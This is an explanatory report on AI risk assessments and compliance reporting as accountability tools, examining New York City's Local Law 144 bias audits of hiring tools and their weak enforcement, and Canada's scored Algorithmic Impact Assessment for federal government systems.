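# Risk assessments and compliance reporting as accountability tools for high-risk AI systems

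## What risk assessments and compliance reports are meant to show

A growing number of laws require companies to look for risks in their artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to record what they found and did. The duty usually applies to high-risk AI systems, which a law singles out because of their use, such as hiring, credit or policing. Each law has its own list of such systems. The duty falls on providers, also called developers, which build a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, which use it in their own work. If an employer buys software for ranking job applicants, the employer is the deployer and the firm that sold the software is the provider. A company that builds a tool for its own use is both.

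These laws rest on the expectation that a company will take more care if it has to look for risks and answer for what it finds. Lawmakers acted on this empirical claim before anyone had tested it much. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) noted a lack of evidence on whether or how such assessments would become effective.

### A report needs a reader who can act on it

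People use "accountability" for almost anything good in government, so a narrow definition helps. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament, auditor or professional body. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences need not be fines, and they need not come from the forum itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. But Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

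On this definition transparency is not accountability. A company can publish a report that no particular body has the job of reading.

Some risk assessments may never be read outside the company that wrote them. *Assessing the Assessments* (2023), by the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), compares assessment duties across jurisdictions. Under the privacy laws of Virginia, Connecticut and four other states, companies must assess risky uses of personal data, but only the state's attorney general can request the assessment, and the public cannot obtain it through freedom-of-information requests.

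Other reports have readers but are not backed by sanctions. British ministries must write impact assessments for the regulations they propose. *Impact Assessment as an Accountability Mechanism* (Ollerenshaw, 2023) found 114 pieces of secondary legislation from 2011 to 2019 whose explanatory papers mentioned an assessment that was missing from the official legislation website. A ministry that skips the assessment faces limited repercussions, because ministers can collectively approve the proposal anyway. A House of Lords committee had suggested letting members of parliament refuse to debate a bill that arrived without its assessment, but the government's revised rules of 2023 contain no measure that strong.

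Bovens himself describes a counterexample. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on the internet. He saw little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet school heads increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. So publication can put some pressure on an organisation even when no reader has formal power over it, provided the organisation expects somebody to read the report.

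Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, but most risk assessments are done before anyone uses the system. An early assessment is closer to a plan, and it starts to work as an account when someone later compares it with what the company did.

### The documents, and who reads them

Laws and companies use overlapping names for the paperwork. The table gives the usual pattern for each document, and individual laws depart from it.

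| Document | Who writes it | When | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The provider, sometimes the deployer | Before release, and again when the system changes | Company staff, and a regulator that requests or receives it |
| Impact assessment | Usually the deployer, often a public agency | Before use | The public under some laws, only a regulator under others |
| Bias audit | An auditor who neither built nor uses the system | Before use, then at intervals | The client in full, the public in summary |
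| Conformity assessment | The provider, or an outside body for some products | Before sale | Regulators, while buyers see only the resulting declaration or mark |
| Public transparency report | The provider | At release or on a fixed schedule | Anyone |
| Incident report | The provider or the deployer | After something has gone wrong | A regulator, often within a deadline |

"Compliance report" is the umbrella term for any of these when a law requires it as proof that a company met its duties.

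A risk assessment covers what could go wrong, how likely and severe it would be, and what the company will do about it. An impact assessment covers the same things but starts from the people a particular use affects. Watkins and colleagues point out that people often confuse impact assessments with audits. An audit tests something narrower about how the system behaves, such as whether it selects men and women at similar rates. This narrowness makes an audit easier to check than a paragraph about "potential effects on community trust", because a second auditor with the same data can repeat the calculation.

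Conformity assessment is a European procedure borrowed from product safety. The provider, or an outside body, establishes that the product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale.

Public reports are most common among developers of large general-purpose models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now routinely publish a "model card" or "system card" with the results of pre-release tests and basic facts about training and limitations. Some also publish broader reports on how they manage risk. Much of this reporting began voluntarily, but the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models now require some of it.

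The questions researchers use to compare laws on risk assessments and compliance reports are a better guide to how much these documents can do than their titles are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records, among other things, whether the result of an assessment must go to an authority and whether the evaluator is independent of the company being evaluated.

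All the documents written in advance share two weaknesses. First, assessors cannot record a harm directly, only a measurable stand-in for it. Watkins and colleagues call impacts "proxies" for harms and warn that the two can diverge. For example, a gap in selection rates stands in for the harm of somebody not getting a job. Second, assessors can only list harms they foresee. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, transcribed on openparliament.ca, the scholar Christian Sandvig divided the harms of algorithms into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones, and feared that the unforeseeable group was quite large. Incident reports exist partly because advance assessments miss these harms.

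### Why lawmakers let companies assess themselves

The case for letting companies assess their own products is older than AI law. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by when government steps in. A rule can prescribe the equipment or steps a firm must use, set a result such as a ceiling on emissions, or require the firm to plan: to identify its own hazards, choose its own controls and keep records of both. Coglianese and Lazer call the last approach management-based regulation, and they expect it to do relatively well where firms differ greatly and the regulator has trouble measuring the result.

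US meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that made meat and poultry plants analyse every stage of processing, identify the points where they could stop contamination, and set a limit for each point. Each plant must also set out how it will monitor those limits and what it will do when a reading crosses one. It chooses the limits and methods itself and needs no approval before it starts. Chemical plants got a similar duty in 1992, after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people.

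High-risk AI seems to meet both conditions. One statute may cover a CV-screening tool, a credit model and a crime-forecasting system, and probably no single technical standard would suit all three. Results are also hard to observe, because rejected applicants rarely learn how a score affected the decision, while the provider holds the training data and test results. Fixed technical rules also become outdated quickly because products change every few months. Watkins and colleagues present impact assessment as an alternative to waiting for slow-moving legislatures to specify what each system may do.

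Assessment duties leave firms some discretion. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst expects profit-seeking firms to use that discretion to weaken the duties. Coglianese and Lazer see a related difficulty for the regulator, who has to decide what counts as "good management" when the law does not define it.

The meat rules also let inspectors read the plant's plan and all its records, and take their own samples. EPIC's comparison found no requirement for third-party testing in the EU's data protection law, Canada's rules for government algorithms, or any of the state privacy laws already enacted. A regulator who can read a company's self-assessment but has no practical way to test the system has to rely on the company's word.

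### From environmental statements to algorithms

Impact assessments were first used for projects such as dams and highways. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the human environment and to publish the result as an environmental impact statement. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recounts that agencies had to respond formally to every comment, even those outside their remit. It also describes problems with the process. Agencies assessed effects piece by piece, and the statements became justifications for a project's impacts instead of a way to hold someone accountable for them.

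Other fields, including privacy and human rights, copied the form. The version closest to AI is the data protection impact assessment in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. An organisation must carry one out before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, such as profiling them automatically and using the profiles to make decisions with legal effects. If the risk remains high despite its safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority. It does not have to publish any of the assessment.

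In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a more open procedure for public agencies that buy or build automated decision systems. Before committing to a system, an agency would publish its definition of automated decision systems and disclose the one it had in mind. It would assess the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to affected communities, and explain how outside researchers could examine it once in use. The public could then comment. Anyone who thought the assessment inadequate could challenge it before an oversight body or, failing that, in court, and the challenge could stop the agency from using the system. Agencies would repeat the process on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

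The right of challenge turns this from disclosure into accountability in Bovens's sense. Reisman and colleagues recognized its importance, warning that without oversight the assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". They also expected vendors to claim trade secrecy. They argued that commercial secrecy is unlikely to cover a system's existence, its purpose or the results of the agency's own assessment, and that agencies should settle questions of secrecy before signing a contract.

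Lawmakers mostly took the self-assessment from the proposal. Canada's federal government adopted an algorithmic impact assessment for its own systems in 2019 and publishes the results. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) found it unclear whether people could contest the findings, and cautioned that publishing details is not a substitute for accountability. The American state privacy laws that extended assessment duties to private companies required less than Canada did, with no publication or outside testing.

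### Four levels of evidence

To say that an assessment law "works" can mean very different things. Suppose that a bank buys a tool for scoring loan applications, and that a law obliges the tool's provider to assess it. The evidence could reach any of four levels:

1. The document exists. The provider files an assessment on time, and it records that the tool turns down applicants over 60 more often than younger people with the same repayment history.
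2. The document is accurate. An outsider reruns the test and gets the same gap, and finds no larger problem that the provider left out.
3. The provider changed the system or its practice because of the assessment. It removes an input that counted against people who had recently left a job, and internal records show that the assessment prompted the decision.
4. Harm fell. Fewer creditworthy older people lose out on a loan than would have done without the law.

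A provider can file an accurate risk assessment and maintain a compliance office without changing its conduct, which researchers call symbolic compliance. Even if the provider does fix its AI system, harm may not fall. If it fixes a lending tool, for example, the bank's loan officers may still refuse the same people by hand.

Even the first level requires knowing which companies had to produce a document. Ollerenshaw's British figures show how a threshold can greatly narrow a duty. In 2017 the government exempted measures with an economic impact below £5 million from its assessment system, and the number of measures that ministries classed as below the threshold rose markedly. A count of missing assessments would not have included any of these measures, because they were exempt.

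Following a rule through separate stages has precedents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed that governments evaluate their rule-making procedures by measuring inputs, process, outputs and outcomes in turn. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) explains that measuring every stage does not prove that the procedure caused the outcome, though it makes a modest inference easier to defend.

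Causation is difficult to establish at the third and fourth levels. A law's effect on harm is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without the law, which nobody can observe. Researchers normally estimate the latter from a comparison group, such as similar firms that the law does not cover. Good comparison groups are seldom available for AI laws because a statute tends to bind every covered company in the jurisdiction on the same date. Providers also sell the same product across borders, so a fix made for one market may also affect firms in the comparison group.

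Evidence that an assessment prompted a change is in emails, meeting notes and earlier drafts, which companies keep confidential. Outsiders who get access may not be free to describe what they saw. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal to place independent assessors inside AI companies, notes that AI evaluations already use non-disclosure agreements. Some effects may also leave no trace because, as Bovens observes, actors anticipate a forum's judgement and adjust beforehand. A provider that quietly drops a bad feature because an assessment is coming will produce a clean assessment, which will appear to have changed nothing.

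Other pressures act at the same time as assessment laws, and their effects can be mistaken for the effects of those laws. In 2018 New Orleans let its contract with the data company Palantir expire after journalists revealed that the city's police had been using the firm's predictive policing system, a case that Reisman and colleagues discuss. No impact assessment was involved, but if an assessment law had taken effect that month, people might have credited the law. A large provider today may face several AI laws, older discrimination law, customers' demands and a newspaper investigation in a single year.

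Governments could more easily show whether a rule works if they decided in advance what to measure. In *Regulating for effectiveness* (2025), the OECD reports that fewer than half of its members build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into rules when they design them. A regulator that did not count wrongful loan refusals before its law took effect will struggle to show afterwards that they fell.

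## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software, as Wright and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024). Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to tools that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Employers must publish a summary of each audit, so researchers have been able to collect the results and look for mistakes. The American state privacy laws keep assessments from the public, so researchers cannot check those in the same way.

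### What an employer has to do

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), an employer first has to decide whether its software is an automated employment decision tool. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, defined this phrase in a rule of April 2023. Software meets this definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached by other means.

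The law can therefore apply to the same software at one firm and not at another. Suppose two firms rent the same program for ranking CVs. One interviews only the fifty top-ranked applicants. At the other, a recruiter reads every CV and gives the program's score the same weight as experience and a writing sample. Only the first firm needs an audit, and applicants have no way to tell which firm that is. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to employers' questions, also excludes software that searches a CV database for people to invite to apply, since those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

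A firm covered by the law must hire an independent auditor and may use the tool only if the latest audit is less than a year old. The auditor must not have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the tool's provider or hold a financial interest in either. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not approve auditors, and the client chooses and pays its own auditor.

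The auditor compares how the tool treated applicants of different sexes and races, normally using "historical data", the records of real people whom the tool assessed. Several employers can pool their records and share one audit. An employer may rely on that audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use "test data", meaning any other data. DCWP set no requirements for test data and no threshold for statistical significance.

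Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

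An employer that skips these steps faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. If an audit showed that a tool rejected every Black applicant, the employer could post the figures and keep using the tool without breaching the law. The employer would probably be breaking other laws against discrimination, but DCWP does not enforce those and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

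The duty also falls on employers alone. DCWP says in its answers that the provider, which the city calls the vendor, is not responsible for an audit of its tool. Wright and colleagues explain that the city has power over employers in its territory but not over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers rent their tools, and typically neither they nor their auditors can see the training data or how the model works. A provider may choose to commission an audit and pass it on to customers. Employers can therefore usually do little about a biased tool except stop using it, and the provider, which is best placed to repair it, has no duty under the law.

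### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members whom the tool advances, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity and for combinations such as Asian women. A sample audit in the city's rule contains 23 ratios.

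People usually judge these numbers by the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US federal agencies that enforce employment law. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. The guideline is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it. Federal support for the legal idea behind it, "disparate impact", has also weakened. Disparate impact protection covers practices that put a group at an unfair disadvantage, whatever the employer intended. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal agency for employment discrimination, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. A low ratio on an employer's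 website is presumably less likely to attract a federal investigation now than when the city passed its law.

A small group's ratio can change a lot with one person's result. The city's sample audit includes 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom 7 advance, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would cover these women. That avoids false alarms, but an employer could treat a small group badly for years without a published ratio to show it.

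For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Few employers use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.33.

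Missing information causes more trouble than either of these problems. Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and DCWP does not let auditors infer it, for instance with software. The auditor reports how many such people there were and leaves them out of the calculation. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far this could shift the result. If *x* applicants are of unknown sex, the extreme cases are that all of them were women and none advanced, or that all of them were women and all advanced. The women's true selection rate then lies between these bounds:

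women selected / (women who applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (women selected + *x*) / (women who applied + *x*)

The method holds the men's rate fixed and divides both bounds by it to get the range for the impact ratio. The table adds 50 applicants of unknown sex to the earlier example.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Women who applied | Women who advanced | Women's rate | Impact ratio |
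|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women, none advanced | 150 | 40 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| All women, all advanced | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Half women, none of those women advanced | 125 | 40 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Half women, all of those women advanced | 125 | 65 | 0.52 | 1.04 |

So the true ratio behind the published 0.8 could be anywhere from about 0.53 to 1.2. (A ratio above 1 means women were selected at the highest rate, so an auditor following the rule would give them a ratio of 1 and men a lower one.) Gerchick and colleagues accept that the first pair of assumptions is unlikely to hold in practice. They also tried a milder alternative, shown in the last two rows, which assumes that the unknown applicants have the same mix of men and women as the known ones. Even then, the range includes both a clear breach of the four-fifths rule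 and nearly equal selection rates.

Auditors could narrow the range with little extra work, because the tool has also assessed the unknown applicants and the auditor can often find out how many of them advanced. If 20 of the 50 did, the range in the example shrinks from 0.53–1.2 to about 0.62–1.0, again with the men's rate held fixed. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to report how many unknown applicants advanced, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws do so.

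### Few employers posted anything

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

Wright and colleagues argue that these numbers do not prove widespread noncompliance. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool at all, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may send its notices by email, which the law allows, or have posted the audit on a page that the students missed. Or it may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have done the audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. Outsiders cannot distinguish between these cases, so they can count the employers that complied but not the ones that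 broke the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

In New York, it is therefore possible to count the audits that have been found, but not the employers that were required to have one. Gerchick and colleagues compare the roughly 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America by revenue, for which they found audits with an industry report that put the share using applicant-tracking software above 98%. That comparison doesn't establish how many of the companies needed an audit, because much of the software may not meet the city's definition.

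Still, some of this silence is probably deliberate, because employers have good reasons not to publish. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination case brought by federal regulators or rejected applicants could cost far more, and a published audit with a low impact ratio would help to start one. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish.

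The definition of a covered tool matters so much that it was disputed before the law took effect. DCWP published two drafts of its rule and revised the definition after comments from employers, providers, law firms and advocacy groups. Groves and colleagues read those comments and concluded that industry lobbying had shaped the definition, according to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues. Lawyers who advise employers now treat whether a tool is covered as an open question in each case. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls the question "highly fact-specific" and suggests that employers work through it with counsel.

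### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. DCWP keeps no public collection, so they searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' own sites. They found 44 reports by eleven auditing firms. The reports contained 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

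In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of ratios in a smaller set of reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If each of the 23 ratios in an audit like the city's sample had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. A single low ratio, especially for a small group, is therefore weak evidence against a tool.

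The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each breakdown as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, a non-White group did badly relative to White applicants. The other 59% showed no clear trend.

Missing data makes most of these figures hard to use. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds wherever an audit gave enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share was 28% under the milder assumption about who the unknown applicants were. The 70% figure is a worst case, not an estimate of how many tools discriminate. But an audit is of little use to applicants if it cannot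 rule out a breach of the four-fifths rule.

Test data was rarer, appearing in 16% of reports, and some of it was clearly unsuitable. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Such scores should be roughly equal across groups however the real tool behaves, so the resulting ratios are not evidence about the tool. Another report used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. These audits were possible because DCWP left the requirements for test data open, which it explained as allowing "flexibility and development of best practices".

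Historical data pooled across employers can hide an individual employer's results. An employer with 200 applicants can post an audit based on tens of thousands of applicants to other firms, and its own impact ratio could be 0.5 while the pooled figure is 0.9. Readers usually could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found what seemed to be the same results for tools from the provider HireVue in the audits of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. The rule permits this, but an applicant to JetBlue may learn very little about the company's own hiring from its audit.

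Outsiders can only partly check accuracy, the second level of evidence, because the applicant records are private. They cannot rerun the calculations, but they can check whether the published numbers are consistent with one another, and often they are not. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of audits reported at least one above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some tables gave selection rates that did not match the counts beside them. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date.

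Companies advertised the results anyway. One provider wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing result.

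Gerchick and colleagues report that auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues described serious difficulty getting the data they thought they needed. The auditors also worried that the law left so much to interpretation that a dishonest firm could pick whichever data made it look best.

Gerchick and colleagues also looked for annual renewals of 25 reports from 2023 and could find a 2024 successor for only 13. The other 12 employers may have let their audits lapse, stopped using the tool, or posted the new report somewhere harder to find.

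### What the state's auditors found

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, which was bound to be difficult. It asks people who complain to name the tool and describe any notice they received, but an applicant whose employer ignored the law has received no notice and probably does not know that a tool was used.

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to Hoodline (2026), a local news site, DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by phoning the city's 311 hotline with complaints of their own. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls went to the wrong place and never reached DCWP. In one case, the hotline told the caller to take the complaint to the employer accused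 of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.)

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. DCWP did not use its formal review workbook or consult the city's technology office when judging potential violations, although both were available.

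The gap between 1 and 17 shows that a regulator may notice little when it reads a report without checking it. The gap does not measure how common violations are, because the 17 are potential breaches, not rulings, and the review left out every employer that had posted nothing. Its 32 companies came from lists of firms with published audits, compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union.

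DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

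The first part of that reply is weak, because an agency that hears almost no complaints, loses most of the test calls and looks only at firms that have already published would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The point about resources is fairer. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave DCWP no power to start its own investigations, but the Comptroller concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it.

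### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in January 2026, and the agency became much more aggressive almost immediately. Gibson Dunn's April survey, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), lists a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms, a lawsuit to shut down a delivery company, and a judgment with over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. None of the cases in the survey concerns a hiring tool.

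In May, Hoodline reported that the Comptroller's findings had prompted a City Council bill for an office to handle complaints about unlawful uses of AI. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change the audit duty. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers at a firm that advises employers, still wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that enforcement of Local Law 144 could get tougher if DCWP carried out the recommendations. They warned clients not to assume that limited enforcement meant they were safe.

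The signs since then point towards more enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's new AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, notes that DCWP has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. If employers follow that advice, Levine's reputation may have done more for compliance than two years of complaint handling, though an inventory is only an early step towards making the tools fairer.

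### Whether audits have changed any tools

On the third level of evidence, Gerchick and colleagues report no case of a provider or employer changing anything because of an audit, but their material was unlikely to reveal one. The audits often lacked a version number or anything else to show whether a tool had changed between 2023 and 2024. Some later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, while others mixed old and new data. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the provider might have fixed the model, or the auditor might have used a different set of applicants.

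Providers have a commercial reason to reduce bias, because their customers have to publish the ratios and an employer choosing between two CV-ranking programs would presumably avoid the one that looks worse. But there are easier ways to get a good ratio. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects data or models that give flattering results. An employer with a bad audit can also decide that the law no longer covers its tool and take down the published results.

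An audit's best outcome may be the hardest for researchers to detect. If an employer learns from its audit that a tool disadvantages Black applicants and stops using it, the employer needs no further audit and can remove the old one from its website six months after the last use. Researchers cannot distinguish this employer from one that kept using the tool and ignored the law. Some of the 12 reports without a successor could belong to either kind of employer.

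There is also no evidence on the fourth level, whether fewer people lose jobs to discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that null compliance prevents researchers from knowing whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. Researchers would also need to know what recruiters did after the tool ranked the applicants. No law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human reviewers, so an applicant who asks for a person instead of the software cannot tell which is fairer.

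Connecticut has borrowed from New York's law, but its rules on hiring tools require employers to give notice instead of conducting an audit. According to Cunningham and Witt, the rules take effect in October 2027. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test their tools even if no regulator checks their websites, though a firm that expects never to face a claim can skip the test.

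## Canada's scored questionnaire for government systems

A Canadian federal department that wants to automate decisions about people must answer a long questionnaire about its system, and the score determines which safeguards it must add. In New York, by contrast, an employer can post an audit with very poor results and keep using the tool.

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making makes the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, compulsory. The directive is an internal policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, so it binds departments and not companies. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* dates the directive's launch to March 2019 and compulsory compliance to April 2020. The board has amended it three times since, most recently in June 2025.

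### Who has to answer, and when

The directive covers software that makes or supports an "administrative decision", meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a visa or a benefit claim. It applies to about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Software supports a decision even if it only gives an officer a score or a summary to consider. A Canadian department that gave a program's score the same weight as a writing sample would therefore need an assessment, while a recruiter in New York doing the same needs no audit. The software doesn't have to be AI. Hand-written rules count if they replace human judgement, but a simple check that an applicant is over 18 does not.

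The directive has some large gaps. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency or national security systems. It also excludes systems that predate April 2020, unless a department significantly modifies them. Research projects are exempt too, but a pilot is covered once its output contributes to decisions about real people.

The duty falls on the deployer, as it does in the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment. A senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the answers even when a company built the software. For example, the Open Government Portal, the government's public data site, lists the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat as publisher of the assessment for a staffing pilot with Knockri, a commercial tool. New York's employers usually cannot inspect the inner workings of the tools they rent. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive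 on Automated Decision-Making* addresses this problem by requiring contracts that preserve the government's right to test a vendor's software, and to let outsiders audit it, when an investigation or court case requires it.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again just before launch. They must publish the second version on the portal, in English and French, and update it on a schedule or when the system changes.

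### How the score works

The May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that add mitigation points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
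| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Safeguards for data quality, fair procedure and privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points give the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, falls into one of four levels. The duties in the table come from the directive's 2023 text.

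| Level | Score | Expert review | Notice to the public | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | None | Software may decide | None |
| 2, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | Software may decide | None |
| 3, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | Notice and a published description of the system | A human | Head of the department |
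| 4, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | As for Level 3 | A human | Treasury Board |

At every level, departments must also test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes, consult their lawyers and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

### A worked example: the pay assistant

Canada's federal payroll has a large backlog of cases, many of them caused by its Phoenix pay system. In Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, released in April 2024, the department assessed a prototype assistant for the staff who work through them. The assistant gathers details of a case, compares them with the pay rules and recommends what to do. A member of staff makes the decision. The department used an earlier edition of the questionnaire, in which its answers earned these points:

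| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Uses personal information | 4 |
| Combines data from several sources | 4 |
| Takes data from an internet- or telephone-connected device | 4 |
| Connects to other IT systems | 4 |
| Makes assessments that require judgement | 4 |
| Works in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation | 3 |
| Serves particularly vulnerable clients | 3 |
| Uses data with a sensitive security classification | 3 |
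| All other answers | 25 |
| **Raw score** | **54** |

The 37 mitigation points were enough for the deduction, which lowered the score from 54 to 45.9. The tool rounded this to 46, which put the system at Level 2. The department therefore had to consult at least one outside expert and publish the review or a summary, post a notice, and analyse how the system might affect people differently by gender and other characteristics. It also had to document the design for staff and explain any decision that denied someone a benefit. Level 2 did not require a human in the loop, although the department had planned for one.

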